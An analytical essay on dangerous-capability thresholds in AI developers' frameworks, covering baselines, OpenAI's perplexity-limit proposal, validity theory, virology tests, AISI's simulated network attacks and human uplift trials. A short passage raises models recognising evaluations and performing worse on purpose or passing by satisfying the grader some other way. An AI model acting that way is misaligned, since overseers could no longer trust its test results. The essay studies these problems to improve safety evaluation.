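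Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the only one in the table that doesn't use a word like "significant" for the degree of help. A model meets it if a team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of specialists. This wording is clearer, but also stricter than a reader might expect. A model could save the team a year of work and still not meet the threshold if the team needed the specialist at the end. The threshold is also hard to test, because a developer would have to find some of the few people who could judge whether the model had replaced them.

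Anthropic defines the size of the harm in its non-novel threshold less precisely than OpenAI does. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. OpenAI would count an attack that killed 3,000 people as severe harm, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would call it catastrophic.

Companies also attach different consequences to similar abilities. If a model crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early.

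### "Significant", "meaningful" and "material"

The Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds of six member companies and says that all of them qualify the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". It concluded that developers have to use their own judgement about how much help is acceptable, which may make results hard to compare between companies. This conclusion is credible partly because the Forum represents the companies that exercise that judgement. "All" is slightly too strong, because the scenarios the Forum reproduces from Meta's framework use "sufficient" and "consistently" instead. Those words describe whether the actor succeeds reliably, which is closer to something that can be counted.

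Developers do use numbers in their thresholds for automating their own research. Anthropic's threshold is met if, among other conditions, AI progress doubles in speed, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years otherwise would. If computation and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9 times, and a doubled rate means 9 × 9, or 81 times. Anthropic says it will compare the rate of progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

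Applying the threshold still requires judgement. Anthropic must find it "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, and it only has to "expect" the doubling. The word "expect" allows a declaration based on future models, like Anthropic's in November 2026.

A threshold for research speed can include a number because a company can measure the speed of its own research every month. Nobody can count how many novices succeed in making a biological weapon, so a number in that threshold would refer to something unobservable. The developer could set a number for its test tasks instead, but that is a cut score, and it is only as good as the tasks. It would probably help more if the threshold described a few cases on each side of the line, showing how much help with a particular step would count as meaningful. Hart's officials make a rule more definite by deciding real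 cases, and a developer could decide some imaginary ones before it has a model to sell.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose researchers could observe novices trying to make a known biological weapon. The novices' success rate is 2% with the tools of 2021, 6% with today's free tools (including AI models from other companies), and 8% with a new model. The new model's developer has said that help is "meaningful" if it at least doubles the success rate.

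Whether the new model crosses the threshold depends on the baseline, even if the model, the novices and the meaning of "meaningful" stay the same. The model raises success to 8%, which crosses the threshold when compared with the 2021 rate of 2% (a 4-fold increase) but not when compared with today's rate of 6% (a 1.33-fold increase).

Each comparison is useful for a different decision. If 1,000 people try, 20 would have succeeded in 2021, 60 would succeed today, and 80 would succeed once the new model is available. A developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know that withholding it would prevent 20 successes. A government deciding whether to screen orders for dangerous materials more strictly would care about the rise from 20 to 80, whoever was responsible. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that a comparison with current resources measures the added risk at the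 time, while a comparison with a fixed year can reveal an increase in absolute ability that calls for a response from society.

The main argument for a fixed baseline is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model multiplies novices' success rate by 1.9 and then becomes one of the free tools in the next developer's baseline. Starting from 2%, success rises to 3.8%, 7.2%, 13.7%, 26.1% and 49.5%. After five releases, about half of novices can make the weapon, but no model has doubled the rate, so none has reached the threshold. Once free tools bring success above 50%, no later model can double it, so none can reach the threshold.

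A fixed baseline has the opposite problem, because almost every new model eventually crosses it. In this example, today's free tools are already 3 times as good as those of 2021. A new model with a success rate of 5% would be worse than all of today's free tools but still 2.5 times as good as the baseline. Its developer would have to put strong safeguards on a product that gives attackers nothing they don't already have. Developers cannot keep doing that, so a very old baseline puts them under pressure to rewrite the threshold or stop taking it seriously. The Forum warns that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run, and calls the choice an open question.

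A third option is to compare the model with everything available today except advanced AI. Textbooks, websites and laboratory equipment have also improved since 2021, and using a baseline from that year attributes those improvements to the model. If novices with today's non-AI tools would succeed 3% of the time, the model's uplift is 2.67 times. OpenAI uses a similar baseline to decide which dangers to track. It asks whether the harm is out of reach with existing tools "but without access to frontier AI", although it gives 2021 as an example date. Anthropic's refusal in 2023 to count other companies' language models had the same effect. With this baseline, developers can't use one another's releases to justify their own, but other changes in the world still count.

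Companies use different baselines, even within a single document. OpenAI's framework uses 2021 as the baseline for biology and 2024 for AI research. Its High threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but does not specify when the bottlenecks have to exist. It is therefore unclear whether a model counts if another company's model has already removed them. According to the Forum, Amazon and Meta in 2025 compared their models with whatever was publicly available at the time.

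A developer could avoid much of the trouble by reporting the result against two baselines and saying in advance which one it will use to decide whether the threshold is met. In the invented example, readers would learn far more from "4 times since 2021, 1.33 times today" than from "meaningful" or "not meaningful".

### What a line can be drawn on

Each of these thresholds concerns ability in one domain. A developer could instead base a threshold on the computation used in training, a general measure of the model's ability, or the estimated risk.

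These quantities become known at different times, and the ones known earlier are less informative about harm. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use. It can follow a general measure during training. It learns what the model can do in biology only after testing it, and it can estimate the risk only after deciding who will get the model and with what safeguards.

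The Frontier Model Forum advises using computation only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A limit on computation alone would miss small but dangerous models and swamp testers with large harmless ones. Limits on risk are difficult politically as well as technically, because somebody has to decide what probability of mass death is acceptable in return for the benefits. The Forum thinks this needs discussion between many parties and countries. A threshold for ability in one domain leaves out how people will use the model, since a model that only approved laboratories can access has the same ability as one that anyone can download.

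Meta's framework started from outcomes. The company listed results it considered intolerable, wrote scenarios that lead to them, and asked whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario. This ties the threshold to the harm, but the word "uniquely" makes the threshold hard to meet, because a model does not uniquely enable a scenario if another company's model also enables it.

Until recently no large developer had proposed a general measure of ability as the basis for shared limits. OpenAI did so in November 2026.

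### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In his view, most of what modern AI can do comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data, and other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining has produced.

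A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, measured over a long text that it did not see in training. If the probabilities of three successive correct tokens were 90%, 50% and 10%, the log-perplexity would be (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) ÷ 3, or about 1.03. The perplexity is *e* raised to that power, about 2.8. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better.

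Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores Pachocki published. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. GPT-4 had about 0.91 and could use chain-of-thought reasoning well, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

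That uncertainty is the best argument for a general measure. A threshold for biology can only catch a danger that somebody has thought of, whereas a limit on perplexity would apply before anyone knew what to look for. It is also better than a limit on computation, because an improved training method lowers perplexity even when computation stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to set limits on.

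The company adopted the idea eight days later (dated from Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could move as safeguards improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold in a series. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and propose using it alongside other evaluations. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Neither Pachocki nor the company proposed a number for the first limit.

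Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki acknowledging several weaknesses himself. The most serious is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their score. The blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's published scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A 2023 agreement among developers not to go much below GPT-4's score would probably have permitted GPT-5.2.

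By another general measure, what people could do with the best models was improving faster than before while OpenAI's perplexity scores were nearly flat. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into an index of AI capabilities. It found that the best score on this index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason.

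Part of the flatness may come from how OpenAI measured. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divided text into tokens differently from later models, and thezvi notes a concern that the scores don't correct for this. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.9, and another divides it into 200 longer tokens with an average of 1.0. The second model has the worse score. But its total for the passage is 200, against 225 for the first, so it predicted the text better. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. (thezvi doubts it.)

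Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would solve that problem, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested doing so. Developers would still need to score their models on the same text. Microsoft's reported score of 0.819 for one of its own models is directly comparable with OpenAI's scores only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI gave it access to the evaluation data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that this data is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code. The Greek outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify the scores.

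A limit would also give developers a reason to aim for a high score, whereas at present they can boast about a low one. A company could easily raise its score by training on less code, for example, while losing little of the model's ability in biology. An agreed limit would therefore need a varied set of texts that developers could not prepare for, and probably an outsider to run the test.

Choosing where to set the limit is also hard. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects the score to improve more slowly as models approach this minimum, with each small improvement bringing a larger jump in ability. Evenly spaced limits, such as 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, would then mark unequal steps in ability. Past scores can be matched with the abilities that appeared at them, but Pachocki concedes that those matches were not obvious in advance.

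A perplexity limit specifies none of the five parts (actor, baseline, task, degree of help, and harm). It therefore avoids most of the disputes over "novice" and "meaningful", since a model's score on an agreed text is either below 0.70 or not. This fits Bridgman's view that concepts should be defined by how they are measured. But if the limit were in the wrong place, its wording wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it describes no danger to compare the number with. A general measure therefore seems better suited to deciding when developers must stop and test than to deciding what they may release. The Frontier Model Forum gives computation a similar role, and OpenAI's insistence on "other evaluations" is compatible with this use.

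OpenAI's proposal still depends on words to define what a developer must do before going past a limit. Pachocki wants the limits to hold until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to the tools that now read a model's chain of thought. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman accept in their post that interpreting shared standards will take some judgement. Someone would have to decide whether a new monitoring tool is good enough, and would need test tasks to find out.

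## Choosing test tasks that stand for the danger

A developer cannot observe the danger itself, so it has to argue from a model's results on safe test tasks. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, which led them to develop a theory of such arguments in the 1950s.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, contrasted two uses of a test. An employer who has job applicants arrange wooden blocks is trying to predict who will do the job well, and he can check the test by comparing scores with how well the people he hires later perform. A psychologist who wants to measure anxiety has no such check, because no single observation settles how anxious a person is. Cronbach and Meehl called such a quality a *construct*.

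Validating a test of a construct such as anxiety takes many kinds of evidence. People whose friends find them tense should score higher, patients with an anxiety disorder should score higher than healthy people, and social class should make little difference. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relations a nomological network. They did not think any result could prove a test valid once and for all. The evidence supports an interpretation of the scores to some degree, and it persuades only people who share roughly the same theory of the construct. If one researcher counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes suppressed hostility, they will disagree about whether a test that picks up both is good.

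The biological thresholds in developers' frameworks refer to a construct in this sense, since nobody has a record of real novices' successes to check a test score against. Because the frameworks don't specify what counts as "meaningful help", a developer and a critic can reasonably interpret the same score differently.

Forty years later Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways a score can mislead. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a written driving exam leaves out steering. Its score can also rise or fall because of something unrelated to the construct. A chemistry exam in difficult English gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of chemistry deserves. A sight-reading test gives too high a mark to a musician who already knows the piece. Messick thought every test has both faults to some extent.

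Faults in a test for dangerous abilities can push the result either way. A model looks safer than it is if it refuses to answer, or if the test leaves out something it is unusually good at. It looks more dangerous than it is if it saw the questions during training, or if the test leaves out the hardest part of the real task.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, adapted this theory to AI. They start with the claim that somebody wants to make with a score. One of their examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer questions of this type, if the questions cover the field and the result holds on similar ones. To claim that the model would also pass a PhD qualifying exam, one must show that scores on the two tests correlate. To claim that it can reason scientifically, one must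 show that its GPQA score agrees with other measures of reasoning and does not just reflect recall.

Salaudeen and colleagues group the evidence under five headings: content (whether the test covers the subject), criterion (whether it predicts some accepted standard), construct (whether it captures the intended ability), external (whether the result holds in other settings), and consequential (what happens when people act on the scores). The wider the gap between the test and the claim, the more of this evidence is needed. They add that a test too weak for a broad claim can still support a narrow one. They also say that the broadest claims would need a map of how AI abilities relate to one another, which nobody has yet made.

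### What a pass or a failure can show

A model's failure at a task is evidence of safety only if the harm requires success at that task. The developer that fears an attack on a city's water pumps might, as one exercise, have a model try to find the computer that controls them. If every attack requires this step and attackers cannot manage it by other means, a model that fails the exercise cannot give them the help they need. The failure shows much less if attackers could skip the step by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

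Passing a test task is evidence that a model is dangerous only if success at the task is close to sufficient for the harm. The model is dangerous if the attackers would have only easy steps left, but it may not be if they would still have to defeat the manual controls at a dozen pumping stations.

Few tasks are strictly necessary or sufficient. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model meets the threshold. Suppose also that models that meet the threshold would pass a certain task 95% of the time, and models that don't would pass it half the time. The task is then nearly necessary but far from sufficient. If the model fails, the chance that it meets the threshold drops from 20% to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 32%.

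Ho and Berg (2025) found this asymmetry when they reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They considered poor scores a good sign and high scores "highly ambiguous".

Failing the task is a good sign that a model is below the threshold only if the model failed because it lacks the ability. If refusals or poor elicitation make 30% of the models that meet the threshold fail the task, the chance that a failing model meets the threshold is about 13% instead of 2%. For example, the developer Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), counts a refusal as a wrong answer on three of its four tests of biological knowledge, so a low score on those tests could come from ignorance or from refusals.

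### A written virology test

Ho and Berg found that developers used three biological tests most often, and they considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio says the test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, focusing on why an experiment went wrong. Many questions include images, and many rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down. Each question has several possible answers, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and nothing else.

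Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. AI models had overtaken them by 2025. That August, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reported that every model it compared scored above the human average on a set of SecureBio's virology questions, with o3 scoring highest. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% without refusing any questions. No expert who had taken the test scored as high, although experts often answered only some of the questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next model, which was released to selected organisations in June.

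The human average is uncertain. The 2025 model card puts it at 40%, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), another OpenAI publication from the same month, gives 22%. Differences in the questions or the scoring could explain this. A model that scored 35% would be worse than the experts by the first figure and much better by the second. Testers also use different parts of the test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses only the 101 questions without images, while SecureBio's 52.0% for GPT-5.5 covers the full set.

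All-or-nothing scoring also makes differences look larger. Suppose each question has five statements to judge, and the judgements are independent. An expert who judges 74% of statements correctly would get 22% of the questions right, because 0.74 to the fifth power is 0.22. A model that judges 88% correctly would get 53% of them right. The model is clearly better, but the scoring turns its 14-point lead on statements into a 31-point lead on questions.

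A real attempt at a biological weapon would involve a lot that the test leaves out. Ho and Berg mention physical skills that people learn only by practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. A real attempt would also involve repeated trial and error. SecureBio deliberately excludes overtly hazardous material from the test. An expert who knew which details mattered wrote each question, but a novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to tell the model.

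Success at the test is fairly close to necessary for a model to help a novice, because novices' experiments will go wrong and a model that cannot work out why would leave them stuck. But the connection is loose, since virologists who score around 22% do this kind of work for a living. Laboratory work therefore cannot require a high score, and a model that scores below the virologists may still give plenty of good advice.

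How much more a person needs to cause harm after a model has answered correctly depends on who that person is. Someone with no laboratory and no practice still faces most of the obstacles, which is the main argument of those who doubt that AI adds much to the risk. Ho and Berg reply that quite a few people already have access to suitable facilities, and that virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. Good written advice may be most of what a laboratory technician lacks. OpenAI's threshold specifies the novice's training but not their resources, so its wording does not settle how much a high score shows about the danger.

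The scores support the claim that today's best models answer written troubleshooting questions better than virologists do. The claim that these models meaningfully help novices needs other evidence, ideally from trials with people. Consistent results from other tests of the same ability would also help, but in August 2025 the results conflicted. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the models that beat the human average on virology questions all scored below the median expert, who scored 42%. Those questions required short written answers, so perhaps the models were better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests unexpectedly give different results, the difference alone cannot show which test is flawed, or whether they measure the same ability at all.

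### A simulated attack on a company network

Hacking tests can resemble real attacks more closely, because a simulated network can run the same kinds of software as a real one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model is given a standard set of hacking tools, and its task is to steal sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps in nine stages. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

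AISI had earlier relied on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These test one skill at a time. A model that succeeds at each step nine times out of ten, without retries, would get through 32 steps in a row only about 3% of the time. Success at separate exercises is therefore weak evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack.

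In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

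AISI's test network lacks the defenses a real attacker would face at a well-run company. It has no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

The missing defenders could lower the success rate a great deal. Suppose that at each step they had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. Only 19% of attacks would get through 32 steps unnoticed, so a success rate of 60% on the undefended network would fall to about 12%. If the chance at each step were 1%, the success rate would be about 43%. The Last Ones cannot show which chance of detection is more realistic, and it would vary between companies.

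AISI suitably limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks, which it said Mythos Preview can attack on its own once it has access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Success at The Last Ones is therefore close to sufficient for harm to weakly defended networks, but far from sufficient for harm to well-defended ones.

A model that fails this task can also enable harm. If it gets stuck halfway, it could still be very useful to a human hacker who takes over. A model may also fail because the testers stopped too early. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that they got further the more computation they could use during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker may be willing to pay for more computation than the testers did.

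AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, is meant to test attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the parts with ordinary office computing, an example of what Messick called irrelevant difficulty. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. That caution seems justified, since the later version of the model completed Cooling Tower too.

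AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, also concludes that tests probably need live defenders now, although such tests cost much more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

If a developer has treated success at The Last Ones as a sign that a model has reached its cyberattack threshold, switching to a test on a defended network could change what the threshold means, because some models that used to pass will now fail. If the feared harm is an attack on well-defended systems, the switch is a correction, because the old test was too easy to represent that harm. But if the feared harm includes attacks on thousands of small firms with poor security, the developer will no longer count some models that could cause it as having reached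 the threshold.

### Leaked questions, recognised tests and safe substitutes

If the questions and answers of a test get into a model's training data, the model can pass from memory. This is called contamination, and testers work to prevent it. OpenAI's 2025 model card reports results on virology questions that SecureBio had kept private. When models could search the web during the test, OpenAI blocked certain sites and reviewed suspicious transcripts by hand for cheating. For another test, OpenAI had scientists write questions about protocols that they had carried out themselves and that were not online. The volunteers in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had to agree not to share the questions outside the study.

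A higher score after training can reflect real improvement rather than contamination. Cronbach and Meehl cite a similar distinction about coaching in schools: the test is working properly if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test result, but it is a poor measure of ability if coaching improves only the test result. In the same way, a model that gets better at virology by training on many virology problems should score higher.

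Developers have a good reason to look for contamination, because it makes a model seem more dangerous than it is. They have less reason to check whether training has removed only the knowledge that a test covers, which makes a model seem safer than it is. Ho and Berg suggest that WMDP, a common test of hazardous knowledge, resembles a science quiz because its makers designed it for research on making models "unlearn" such knowledge. If a model unlearns only the answers to the quiz, its score will fall much more than the danger does.

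Keeping a test's questions secret protects the test but makes it harder to judge. Ho and Berg found that companies often described their private tests so briefly that outsiders could not tell what the tests measured. Publishing a few sample questions, as the makers of many public benchmarks do, gives outsiders something to examine while keeping the rest secret.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on cases where a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded. OpenAI later clarified that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures against its findings on test recognition. That warning was about how the model behaves, but the problem could also affect tests of what a model can do. A model might fail a task it can do because it performs worse when it recognises a test, or pass a task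 it can't do by satisfying the scoring program some other way.

Some tasks are artificial because a realistic version would be dangerous. The surest way to find out whether a hazardous biological design works would be to make it in a laboratory, but that would create the threat. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test of biological design, instead compares a model's proposals with a hidden collection of 187,695 measurements from earlier experiments. These measurements give the test a factual standard of correctness, but it can score only changes that somebody has already measured.

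The ProtocolQA questions about faulty protocols are artificial in another way. They use published laboratory protocols with a step altered or removed. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear how a model's success at finding the error relates to danger. Artificial tasks may also be easier for a model to recognise as tests. For example, a capable model might notice that it is odd for nobody on a company network to react to an intruder.

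### When an imperfect task is good enough

A test can arguably be useful without resembling the danger, as the employer's blocks were. If higher scores generally go with greater danger, the test ranks models in the right order and gives warning before any of them can do serious harm. Some evidence supports this. Salaudeen and colleagues note that when a change in method improves scores on several benchmarks, it tends to improve performance on new tasks too. Ho and Berg value benchmarks as the only biological tests that allow easy numerical comparisons between companies and over time. AISI could see models getting further into The Last Ones well before one of them finished it.

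Ranking models is enough to decide which ones to examine more closely, and it can also support a claim about added risk. Reflection rated the biological risk from Beam, whose weights anyone can download, as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially add to the threat from comparable open models. Beam scored 48.5% on a test of general molecular biology, well above the experts' 33%, but it came eighth of the thirteen open models compared. The ranking is decent evidence that Beam adds little to what people can already get, but no evidence that the models already available are safe. Under a threshold with a fixed baseline, a developer would have to consider the risk from those models as well.

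The order can be wrong if models lose marks for different reasons, such as refusing more often or being unable to read images. It also becomes unreliable once all the strong models score near the top. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes looking at how models reached their correct answers, since the transcripts may reveal differences that the scores do not. Cronbach and Meehl gave similar advice about testing people. If students get mathematics questions wrong because they misread them, a low score does not mean they are bad at mathematics.

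An early warning is enough to justify a response when the burden of responding is small compared with the harm it might prevent. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons. Ho and Berg did not consider the existing tests strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

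A more disruptive response needs better evidence. Before halting development for a year because a model passed a test, a developer would want to know that few other obstacles would prevent the harm. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that the same score can justify going ahead in one setting and stopping in another. They recommend deciding beforehand how much risk is acceptable, requiring stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater, and publishing the reasons for the decision.

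Imperfect tasks are least adequate when a model scores well and its developer still wants to declare it below the threshold. The developer may be right, because the real undertaking may include obstacles that the model cannot help with. But a test that omits those obstacles cannot show this, so the developer would have to name them and give separate evidence that they would stop the people the threshold describes. Otherwise it could dismiss any high score by calling the test unrealistic, which was already true when it chose the test.

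## Measuring uplift with human participants

Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether a model that beats virologists on a written test also helps novices. These trials compare people who have the model with a control group who have only the baseline tools. They can take months, and developers have run few. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic, though OpenAI and Meta had run some on earlier models.

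### Who takes part and what counts as success

Researchers first have to decide who counts as a novice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they fit OpenAI's description of a novice fairly well. At Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set a minimum level of education as well as a maximum for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which studied plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Their biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.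 The maximum matters because people who already know the subject do well without the model, so it has less room to improve their results.

The researchers then assign people to groups, ideally at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. Keeping AI away from the control group now takes some effort. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging, and let people read forums but not post in them. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI tools to help with the study. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

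Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also having the model do the task alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial with computer-based problems, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. A trial with novices can therefore understate how much a model helps someone who uses it well.

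Laboratory staff can measure success, for example by checking whether cells are still alive after several rounds of growth. The staff who assessed samples for Hong and colleagues did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers changed one criterion after the trial ended, lowering the amount of virus participants had to produce to a fifth of the original target because the supplies provided were too small to reach it. They did not yet know who had used models, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either group. Written plans are harder to judge, because someone has to write a marking scheme and decide what each part of the plan is worth.

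### Ratios and differences

Suppose 1 in 1,000 novices can complete a dangerous task without a model, and 5 in 1,000 can with one. The model makes success five times as likely, which sounds alarming, but it raises the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Multiplying that difference by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes, so if 10,000 people try, 40 more will succeed. When success is already common, the ratio can look small even though the difference is large. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the control group managed to grow cells, compared with 68.8% of the group with models. The ratio is only about 1.25, but the difference is 13.5 percentage points, so 135 more people out of 1,000 would succeed.

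Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks scored in different units. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a warning that the model gives people an ability they lacked. This interpretation makes sense if the true success rate without the model is zero. But if 2% of novices can do the task unaided, a control group of ten will contain no successes about 82% of the time, so an infinite ratio in a small trial may be very weak evidence of a new ability.

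Some researchers report a third measure, the odds ratio. Odds are the number of successes divided by failures. The abstract of *LLM Novice Uplift* states that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of 12 percentage points, or a factor of roughly 3.4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the 4.16 figure as if it were a ratio of accuracies.

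Anthropic set limits on both the ratio and the difference when it tested Claude Opus 4. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude, with its safeguards removed so that it would not refuse. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average. People with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times.

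Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. An uplift of 5 times or more, or a difference of at least 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, but too close to the limit for Anthropic to rule out that it had reached the threshold.

That caution seems right, because groups this small give an imprecise ratio. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 points either side of the average for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If that spread is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the uplift is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, and the limit of 2.8 is well inside it.

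No model could have scored in the range for significant risk in this trial, because the control group scored 25%. Even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points, and a model could reach either upper limit only if the control group scored 20% or less. This did not undermine the decision on Opus 4, because Anthropic used the trial to see whether it could rule out significant risk from the model, and only the lower limit matters for that.

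The ratio also depends on how easy the marks are to earn. Suppose 15 of every 100 marks on such a test were for basic points that everybody got right, and the markers removed them. The control group's score would fall from 25% to 12%, and the Opus 4 group's from 63% to 56%. The uplift would rise from 2.5 to 4.8 times, although the participants' plans were the same. Something similar happened in the other direction with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Vaccaro and colleagues list its original uplift as 2.1 times, while the Opus 4 system card gives 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated marking scheme. The new scheme may well be better, but keeping the old limits under it changes which models reach the threshold.

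### Plans, laboratory work and correct answers

The participants in the laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks, three of which model the core steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which supplies they needed.

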